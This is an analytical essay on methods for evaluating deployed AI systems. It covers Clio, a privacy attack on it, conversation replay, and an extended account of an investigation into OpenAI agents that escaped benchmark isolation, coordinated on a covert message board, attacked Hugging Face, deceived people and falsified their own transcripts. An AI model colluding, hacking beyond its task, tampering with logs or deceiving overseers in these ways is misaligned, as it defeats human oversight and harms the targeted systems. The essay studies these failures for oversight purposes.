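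These results are good evidence that Clio can measure how common a familiar topic is. They are much weaker evidence that it can detect rare misuse, because the topics averaged about 1,000 conversations each. Clio also received the list of correct topics before the final assignment, and a new kind of misuse would not be on any list. In a version without the list, the groups looked sensible, but that was a judgement by eye. Real users who want help with a crime may disguise their requests or spread them over several conversations. Finally, the test measured whether Clio identified the topic, not whether it would notice a harmful reply on an innocent topic.

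The privacy protections also have limits. In Anthropic's own check of 5,000 raw conversations, about 10% contained private information, and none of the final group descriptions did. But Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026), in *CLIOPATRA*, showed that an outsider who can add conversations to the data may be able to make a description reveal someone else's private information. Using a local copy of Clio and invented medical chats, they recovered the medical history in up to 65% of cases. The attack worked less often when the dataset was large.

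Anthropic acknowledged the general risk. In August 2026 it published a privacy audit in which outside auditors could not identify any users. Annamalai and colleagues object that the audit didn't cover researchers, or people they know, planting conversations in a study. The disagreement is mainly about whether anyone could plant enough conversations in practice. Larger minimum group sizes might make that harder, but they would also remove more of the rare cases.

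### Common uses and broad trends

Group summaries are enough for claims about what many people do. In Clio's 2024 analysis of a million conversations, web and mobile app development was the largest category, at over 10%. Misclassifying a few percent of conversations would hardly affect the conclusion that programming is a common use. Anthropic now uses the same approach to track the economic effects of AI. Its *Learning curves* (2026) covered a week of usage in February, and by June the company was sampling conversations every day (Anthropic, 2026).

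Anthropic planned to keep upgrading the Claude models inside Clio, and a new model may label the same conversation differently. An apparent change in how people use Claude over time could therefore come from the new model's labelling. Running the old and new models on the same conversations would show how much of the change was real.

In spring 2026, Anthropic let three outside groups design their own studies: a Stanford lab that studies language technologies, an Oxford lab that studies human information processing, and METR. Anthropic reports that each group studied about 250,000 conversations and saw only categories and percentages. The Stanford group found, for example, that in over half of conversations, people delegated consequential tasks to Claude.

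The results depended heavily on the wording of the researchers' questions. A badly worded question could produce misleading categories, and such errors were hard to catch because nobody could read the conversations. The groups therefore tested their questions on WildChat, a public collection of chats whose users had agreed to publication. Some questions that worked well there still gave misleading results on Claude conversations, which are less casual and less often about creative writing. METR had a better check for one of its measures. It compared Claude's estimates of how long tasks would take with known completion times from an earlier study of software developers, and the two were correlated.

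Anthropic also altered or removed some categories that described how users got around its safeguards. This affected less than 5% of the categories and conversations in each study, and Anthropic told the researchers what it had changed. The changes probably have little effect on a study of ordinary work, but a safety evaluator might need those categories.

A harm that researchers define in advance is easier to measure than an unexpected one, because a model can look for it in every conversation, even if the cases don't form a group. Anthropic did this with about 1.5 million interactions from one week in December 2025, looking for signs such as emotional attachment to Claude or dependence on it. It found no meaningful potential for what it calls "disempowerment" in the vast majority. Again, how much to trust a low figure depends on the model's error rates.

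### Donated and simulated conversations

Researchers who want to study the exact wording of a harmful reply can ask users for their conversations. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) used chat logs from 19 participants, including people who reported psychological harm from using chatbots. Some logs came directly from users through a survey that an ethics board approved. A non-profit supplied other logs with consent, after removing identifying details.

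In one case, a user asked a chatbot for a ritual message that would preserve its personality despite the safeguards. The user pasted the message into several conversations and kept revising it until the chatbot told the user, "You built a symbolic consciousness scaffolding". Someone has to read the replies to see how the chatbot encouraged the user's belief. Clio might well have grouped these conversations with ordinary role-play.

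Nineteen volunteers can't show how common such harm is. People who don't think a chatbot has harmed them are unlikely to answer the survey, even if it has. The researchers also excluded logs that weren't in English, were hard to process or showed no signs of delusion. Donated logs are therefore useful for showing that something happens and how it develops, but poor for estimating how often it happens.

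Evaluators can freely read simulated conversations, since no real user is involved. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes how the digital bank Nubank tests customer service agents on simulated customers before real customers use them. A batch of 100 conversations takes less than ten minutes, and the tests have caught agents failing to use their tools correctly. But tools that would change real records return invented responses instead, and keeping the simulation realistic takes continual work. The researchers find the simulation useful for development decisions but still rely on results from real customers when deciding what to deploy. A simulation can also miss a harm if no simulated customer behaves in the way that causes it.

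### Replaying real prompts on a new model

OpenAI has tested a method that stays closer to real use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took conversations with an older model, cut each one off after a user's message and had a new model write the next reply. AI graders then looked for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as deceiving the user about tool use. After release, the researchers compared the predicted rates of misbehaviour with the rates in real conversations.

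The study covered about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. For prohibited content whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, replaying conversations correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in 12 of 13 cases. OpenAI's usual test, which uses prompts that had caused trouble before, was right in 7 of 13. An AI detector classified about 5% of real conversations as evaluations, a similar share of replayed ones, and at least 98.9% of conventional test runs.

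Predicting the actual rates was harder. For GPT-5.4, replaying was no better overall than assuming that every rate would match the previous model's. The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser to do sums while pretending to search. The method predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Most of this error came from differences between the test set-up and the real product, so better engineering may reduce it.

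The researchers also looked for new kinds of misalignment in real GPT-5.4 conversations and found none. With about 700,000 conversations, they calculated that they should have detected any type that occurred in more than about one in 35,000. This assumes that their AI auditor finds every new type that appears at least ten times, but the evidence for that is thin because they could test it on only one new type, calculator hacking. Williams and colleagues also point out that a catastrophic failure that happens once in ten million conversations would probably not appear in a replay of one million.

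Replaying conversations doesn't remove the privacy problem either, because a person usually needs to read the user's messages to make sense of the new model's reply. OpenAI removed identifying information, used only conversations from people who let it use their data to improve its models, and published only aggregate figures. Letting OpenAI use data to improve its models is a weaker permission than letting an outside evaluator read the conversation.

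Evaluators can read WildChat conversations instead, because its users explicitly agreed to the release of their anonymised chats. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of these conversations on each of three models. The rates predicted from the replays were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent ChatGPT data. The replays correctly predicted which of two models would do better 64% of the time. An outside evaluator could read every reply in such a test, but the prompts date from 2023 and 2024 and come from people using a free chatbot, so they would be a poor guide to how a current agent behaves with access to someone's email account.

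### Human review of flagged accounts

None of these substitutes can establish what a model wrote to a particular user who hasn't donated the conversation, so someone has to open the real record. When Anthropic uses Clio to enforce its rules, it turns off the minimum group sizes and the final privacy check, and staff can trace results back to accounts. Only a few authorised people can see these results. If a group looks suspicious, designated staff may read the flagged conversations in a secure environment. Anthropic does not automatically ban accounts based on Clio's groups alone.

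This is a reasonable compromise for investigating suspected abuse, since it limits reading to conversations where there is already some reason to look. But, as with any scanner, measuring what the flagging missed would require reading a large random sample of unflagged conversations, most of them innocent. An outside evaluator could set the sampling rule and rubric, then have the company's authorised staff read the conversations and return only the labels. Some synthetic cases could be mixed in to test the readers. The evaluator would still depend on the company to draw the real sample honestly, unless users in that sample agreed to let the evaluator read their conversations.

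## The Hugging Face incident: 1,300 transcripts and AI readers

In the summer of 2026, METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit AI safety group, investigated a group of OpenAI agents. The investigators had a lot of text to read and little time to read it. User privacy was not an obstacle, because the agents had been taking a test.

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent has to break into a program through one specified vulnerability and retrieve a hidden flag. OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them found a way to leave messages for each other. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt learned in three visits to OpenAI's offices,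 totaling six days.

### More text than three people could read

The three investigators received about 1,300 transcripts, all with the raw chain of thought, and a copy of the agents' main message board, which held over 70,000 messages and files. Many transcripts were millions of tokens long. If they averaged two million tokens, reading them all at 50 hours per million would take 130,000 hours, or about 65 years of full-time work.

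AI agents therefore did most of the reading. The investigators used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and spent about $400,000 worth of free credits. OpenAI raised their limit from 40 million tokens a minute to 400 million. At that rate, processing a set of this size once would take less than seven minutes. The investigators read many of the messages themselves. They also read passages from the transcripts, most of which an AI had picked out, and spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers.

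Sol was an awkward choice of reader because about 5% of the agents in the attack ran on it. Nearly all the others ran on an unreleased internal model.

### Testing whether the set was complete

On their first visit, the investigators worked with about 80 transcripts and then received some 200 more. OpenAI had found these by searching for signs of known steps in the intrusion. Such a search is a sensible way to find examples, but its results make a poor sampling frame because it might miss an agent that did something nobody yet knew about.

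The message board was a separate record of what the agents had written, so if the set of transcripts was complete, it should include the author of every message on the board. To check this, the investigators drew 100 messages at random (leaving out files) during the second visit and had an AI agent look for each message's author. Fifteen of the messages were about the attack on Hugging Face, and the AI found the author for only three of these. OpenAI later searched more thoroughly and found six.

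A sample of 15 messages is too small for a precise estimate, since three out of 15 is compatible with anything from 4% to 48% of the relevant messages. OpenAI then repeated the test with 2,000 random messages. About 300 were clearly about the attack, and OpenAI traced 25% of those to the set. Because the search missed some authors in the set, OpenAI estimated that the set contained roughly 30% of the relevant activity, which means the investigators had been working without most of the evidence.

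The investigators had already asked for broader data on 3 August. OpenAI chose then to go ahead with the existing transcripts and describe their limitations, because assembling everything would have taken a lot more time. On 12 August it sent the investigators the 30% figure and invited them to return and study a fuller set. The small test seems to have helped them get more than four times as many transcripts.

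The new set had a much simpler definition. It contained every ExploitGym transcript from either model between 7 and 13 July that mentioned the main message board in a particular form. The search returned 1,196 transcripts, some of which the investigators already had. Anyone with access to OpenAI's records could repeat the search, and its results didn't depend on what OpenAI already believed about the attack.

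The investigators then repeated the trace with 100 new random messages:

| Result of the search | Messages |
|---|---|
| Found the exact action that wrote the message | 93 |
| Found the likely author but not the action | 6 |
| Found no author | 1 |

In most of the six cases, the transcript ended before the message appeared, or a technical reset had wiped that part of the run. (The detailed breakdown of these cases adds up to seven, so one message may appear in it twice.)

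From the trace, Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents in their set were responsible for "well over 95%" of the activity on the board, but that the transcripts contain only a bit over 90% of it. Sampling error alone would allow figures as low as 94.6% and 86%, so the first claim is slightly too strong. A separate estimate that the resets had destroyed 3% to 4% of the agents' activity fits the trace.

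AI agents also did the tracing. If they overlook an author, the set seems less complete than it is, as happened when they found three authors and OpenAI found six. The set seems more complete than it is if they invent a match. Invented matches are easier to catch, because a person can open the transcript at the cited action and check for the message.

The test also covers only messages that were still on the main board. Agents communicated in other places too, but OpenAI estimates that at least 95% of the unsanctioned messages sent through the same internal system were on this board. That figure is consistent with the investigators' understanding, though they did not check it carefully. The test also could not include messages that agents had deleted before OpenAI copied the board on 20 July. By then, agents had gained administrator access to the system that hosted it. Wijk and colleagues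 found attempts to delete messages but none that succeeded, and they think deletions are unlikely to have materially changed the record.

### What the fuller set changed

The word "PHASEONE" kept appearing in the messages, and the investigators at first took it for a stage in one of the agents' projects. With the fuller set, they could trace nearly every message to its author, and they learned that PHASEONE was an agent's name. They also now had good evidence that names on the board usually belonged to consistent agents, which they had been unsure about before.

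This changed their account of how organised the agents were, which they had still been very unsure about after the second visit. Once they knew who had written and read each message, they could follow projects from one agent to the next. They found that, while it was active, one agent had sent about 10% of all the assignments on the board. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that came from it, sometimes through several intermediaries. A set with 30% of the activity would have been missing links in many of these chains.

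The investigators also had AI agents classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. For about 60%, the main goal was to find out how the automatic scorer worked, and for about 30% it was to get solutions or other agents' transcripts. These findings differ from early accounts of the motive, such as The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, which appeared before the investigation and gave the goal as stealing solutions to the test.

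These percentages are rough because the investigators did not have time to inspect the labels carefully, and they believe the two motives were often hard to tell apart. But the general finding makes sense given the test. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30% to 40% of the target programs can't be exploited through the specified vulnerability, and many agents had already concluded that their task was impossible. They would have had no legitimate solution to steal, so they looked for a way to fool the scorer. It would have been hard to use Hugging Face's server records to distinguish these motives, since an agent might download the same file for either reason.

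### Twelve sweeps by an AI reader

The investigators ran twelve sweeps with Sol to search the full set for particular kinds of behaviour. In each sweep, Sol read every transcript in the largest pieces it could process at once and listed the most relevant passages. It explained what was happening in each passage and rated its importance from 1 to 5. An AI agent then read the highest-rated passages and a random selection of the others, looked up some of the surrounding text and wrote a report for the investigators.

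| Behaviour that Sol looked for | Result |
|---|---|
| Taking part in the attack | About 700 agents |
| Communicating away from the main board | Several other channels |
| Deleting or changing messages | Failed attempts, plus a channel that the sweep for other channels had missed |
| Hacking others on the way to Hugging Face | No major target except OpenAI itself, on a quick reading |
| Joining large projects | Little time to read the analysis |
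| Organising in teams | Little time to read the analysis |
| Helping other agents without benefit to itself | Many examples |
| Deceiving people | Some examples, including misleading descriptions of malicious changes |
| Evading automated security checks | Little time to read the final analysis, but examples from an earlier version |
| Tampering with transcripts | Many attempts, and at least 96 transcripts with falsified entries |
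| Manipulating its own chain of thought to fool the scorer | No evidence |
| Alerting a person | Three to six agents considered it and none did it |

A person who read one of these reports was two steps away from the transcripts, because one AI had chosen the passages and another had interpreted them. The AI agents' analysis was far shorter than the transcripts, but it still ran to well over a thousand pages. It was often hard to follow and did not always highlight the most important findings. For three of the twelve sweeps, the investigators did not manage to read and use much of the final analysis.

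The investigators spot-checked what they could by going back to passages the AI had cited and reading some parts of transcripts that they had picked at random or that OpenAI researchers had pointed out. Isolated messages and bits of reasoning made little sense without a lot of context, so checking even a single claim could be slow.

The investigators do not report a sensitivity for any of the sweeps, though there are signs that it varied. The sweep for attempts to alert a person returned ten cases, of which at most six were real, so its precision was between 30% and 60%. Nobody knows how many real cases it missed. The share of agents found to be interested in tampering with their transcripts depended heavily on the definition. It was at least 20% in the final sweep, which the investigators think was too strict, and around 50% in earlier sweeps with looser criteria.

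The investigators did properly test one part of the AI agents' work, the estimates of when actions happened. The transcripts lacked times for individual actions, so the AI agents wrote software to estimate them from clock readings that happened to appear in the transcripts. The investigators hid about 139,000 of these readings, one at a time, and compared each with the software's estimate. Half the estimates were within about 12 seconds and 99.8% were within five minutes. OpenAI also supplied the exact times of 20 actions, and the estimates for these were off by a few minutes at most. The method is less reliable where clock readings are sparse, and the worst estimate was about nine hours off.

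This was possible because the correct times were available. No similar answer key exists for whether an agent meant to deceive someone. The investigators would have had to create one by reading transcripts closely, and they had little time for that.

### What the AI readers got wrong

Some of the mistakes were ordinary. While preparing an early figure, an AI agent left out a large amount of data, and the investigators did not notice for some time. Another agent reported made-up differences between two sets of transcripts. Someone can find errors like these by recounting the records or comparing the two sets directly, but they first have to suspect that something is wrong.

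A misleading description is harder to catch because every fact in it may be true. In one transcript, an agent used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to a private Hugging Face project and labelled it as something harmless. The AI agent that wrote up the episode never clearly stated that the act was malicious and deceptive. The investigators asked a second AI agent to review the write-up, and it suggested that the write-up might have made the behaviour sound *too* concerning, since the agent in the transcript had got approval from other agents on the message board.

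The second opinion was worse than the first because it treated permission from fellow attackers as making the act more acceptable. In The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, Wijk, METR's chief scientist, called the AI analysis "very credulous" and said the rogue agents' reasoning had often swayed it.

Wijk and colleagues worry that an AI reader adopting an agent's point of view may make the agent's deception sound more innocent and repeat the agent's inflated opinion of its own achievements. Their evidence on coordination is fairly well protected against inflated claims because they could trace messages between agents. They have no comparable check on how the AI readers described deception.

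The AI readers also missed falsified transcripts in an early sweep for deception, and the investigators discovered them only in follow-up work on the third visit. Missing data probably doesn't fully explain this, because about 20 of the 285 transcripts in the first set would have contained falsified entries if they were as common there as in the final set. Once the investigators knew what to look for, they added a sweep for tampering and found 96 cases. That sweep also missed several, including one by the agent that had started the message board, so the true number is probably somewhat higher.

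Wijk and colleagues believe a reasonable human researcher with the same instructions and enough time would have avoided most of these errors. Better prompts helped somewhat. The team also expects that it missed some errors, which is likely, since it found the known ones through limited spot checks and follow-up questions.

### Could the AI reader have lied?

Wijk and colleagues could not rule out that Sol had deliberately misled them. During the incident, agents running on Sol had cooperated with other agents in activity they knew was unwanted. The investigators also suspected that reading so many transcripts about collusion might make Sol more inclined to collude. They noticed no specific lie, but were not confident that they would have detected one.

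Some findings would hold even if the AI reader were dishonest, because a person can read the passages in which agents discuss the attack. One agent wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra", where "HF" means Hugging Face. A reader that wanted to protect the agents would have had no reason to invent this. Findings that something was absent or rare are more vulnerable to a bad reader. According to the AI's report, the agents frequently reasoned about evading automated security checks but only very rarely about evading people. A careless, credulous or dishonest reader could produce that result by leaving cases out.

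The OpenAI researchers who spoke to the investigators had the same impression, and OpenAI's ongoing monitoring for severe deception had found nothing notable in the transcripts covered so far. But this evidence came from the company under investigation.

A model from another developer would have been a useful second reader, since it would be less likely to share Sol's habits or to side with copies of Sol. Planting some transcripts with known acts of deception would also have helped. Neither method would completely rule out lying; for example, a model might recognise the planted cases and report only those.

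### Raw records can also be false

The agents had falsified entries in about 7% of the transcripts, so even raw records need checking against independent ones. They did this because they expected the scorer to read the transcripts for signs of cheating, but OpenAI's version of the test did not include such a check.

All the falsified entries the investigators found were small, obvious tests. They found no agent that had used falsification extensively to hide what it was doing. They admit that a sufficiently good falsification might leave nothing to find, but argue that the gap between these tests and an undetectable cover-up is so large that they would have expected to see some cases in between. This argument is reasonable for the week they studied, when the agents were openly discussing their progress on the board. It is weaker for the days after 13 July, when agents gained further control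 of OpenAI's systems and for which the investigators had no transcripts.

Financial auditors prefer original documents to copies, but this only makes sense if the person under audit can't alter the originals. In this case, the agents had altered some of them. An AI evaluator therefore needs a record that the agent could not access, just as an auditor who doubted a company's cash records would write to its bank.

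The investigators had a few such checks. Hugging Face reported that it had cut off access to its systems on 13 July, and the transcripts show agents losing access at that time. According to The Decoder, Hugging Face counted roughly 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days. Checking a sample of those actions one by one against the transcripts would be a stronger test than matching the dates. Wijk and colleagues relied on Hugging Face's and OpenAI's published timelines for technical details of the attack.

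The message board was also useful because it was separate from the transcripts, although agents could write to it and may have been able to change it later. A message with no matching action in its author's transcript is a sign that the transcript is incomplete. In the trace, the usual explanations were resets and truncated transcripts, and most transcripts lacked a small amount of activity for reasons like these. OpenAI said it had not redacted the transcripts, and the investigators saw no sign that it had.

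In a post on 6 October 2026, METR argued that AI systems are starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour, and that developers should therefore treat the tools that record their actions as security-critical infrastructure. For an evaluator, this means checking who could write to a log before examining its contents.

### Thirty excerpts for the public

The investigators' private report to OpenAI contained over 100 excerpts from the agents' chain of thought. OpenAI limited the public version to 30, citing intellectual property, so the investigators paraphrased many of the others for public readers.

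Wijk and colleagues clearly mark each paraphrase and the parts they were unsure how to interpret. In one case they were so uncertain that they didn't offer a paraphrase, because it would have given a false impression of precision. This is careful practice, but outside readers still can't test the interpretation, because a paraphrase replaces the agent's words with the investigators' own. Whether an agent was planning a deception or only considering one may depend on a few words in a very compressed sentence.

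The investigators drafted much of their report outside OpenAI's offices, when they could no longer consult the transcripts. One agent, for example, seemed to agree to wreck its own task in an experiment that might help the others. The AI agent that analysed this episode hadn't made clear whether the first agent went through with it, and the investigators were already off site when they added the story, so they couldn't check. In another case, they had lost track of which agent had produced a piece of reasoning.

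They had direct access to raw outputs for six days. After that, they worked largely from excerpts, notes and AI summaries, much as their readers would. If they had kept that access until publication, they could have settled such questions in minutes.

### The dispute over OpenAI's terms

The Indian Express reports that OpenAI "dictated the terms" of the investigation and limited it to the week of the attack. The official period was longer, from 26 June to 13 July, but nearly all the transcripts the investigators reviewed were from 7 July or later. Agents had been using unsanctioned message boards during training since May, and they continued to compromise OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. OpenAI excluded both from the investigation. OpenAI's 38-page report covers the full two months, but in less depth, and the investigators did not see it before publication.

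The agreement allowed the investigators to answer seven questions about what the agents did and why. They could not examine whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, or how their behaviour had arisen in training. One of the seven questions, requested by OpenAI, was whether the benchmark had contributed to the misbehaviour. It was a fair question, and the impossible tasks do seem to have contributed. But a developer has an interest in that answer, and the investigators could not examine whether OpenAI's training had also contributed.

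In July, METR had set out what outside researchers would need for a thorough investigation of this kind. The Decoder summarises METR's proposal, which can be compared with what the investigators got.

| What METR proposed | What the investigators got |
|---|---|
| Ability to run every model involved | Sol, but not the model behind about 95% of the agents |
| Complete transcripts or environments for reconstructing the incident | A nearly complete set of transcripts for agents on the main board, in a limited period |
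| Interviews with staff | In-depth conversations with nine researchers |
| Searches of training data | None, since the origins of the behaviour were out of scope |
| Weeks or months for a full investigation | Six days on site |

The investigators could not run the model, which seriously limited what they could learn. Transcripts show what the agents did in one set of circumstances. To find out what caused that behavior, the investigators would have had to change the instructions or make the tasks solvable, then run the same model again. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident, and that its own researchers could not use it either. That may have been a sensible precaution, but it meant nobody outside OpenAI could test an explanation.

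The terms also gave OpenAI influence over the published account. The investigators could describe the general scope and terms of their work, but OpenAI could redact any other non-public information. They stated, as METR does in its reviews of risk reports, that they had noted every redaction important to their conclusions. They also changed the report's structure, emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's feedback. They acknowledged that they did not want to discourage companies from inviting outsiders to investigate future incidents, and that this affected some of their judgement calls.

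Critics can fairly object that an investigation is not fully independent if the company under investigation sets its dates, questions and length, and can decline to invite anyone next time. On a related point, Suhas Subramanyam, a Democratic member of the US House of Representatives, told The Indian Express that he could not be sure the incident was unprecedented because companies report such incidents voluntarily. He wants reporting to be mandatory.

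Wijk and colleagues reply that it would have been "completely infeasible" to study so much data in the time they had without AI help, and they stand by their substantive conclusions. They also say OpenAI gave them unusually broad access. While its own investigation was still going on, the company shared over a thousand unredacted transcripts, let them process the data unusually quickly and invited them back twice when the evidence turned out to be incomplete. They call the exercise an excellent precedent.

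The reply about AI help is partly convincing, because three people could not have read 1,300 transcripts even in six months. But OpenAI's terms also limited the investigators to six days. With several more weeks and the same AI readers, they could have read the neglected analyses, labelled a random sample of transcripts by hand and measured how much the sweeps had missed. This would have given them a better idea of how far to trust the AI.

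The claim about access is also fair by the standard of what AI companies have usually allowed, since few outside evaluators have seen so much raw reasoning from a developer's unreleased model. By the standard of METR's own proposal, the access was good for establishing what happened on the message board but poor for establishing why the model behaved that way. OpenAI has allowed more time for other work. According to METR's updates, a METR employee and a Redwood Research employee spent three weeks testing OpenAI's internal system for monitoring agents and found several new vulnerabilities.
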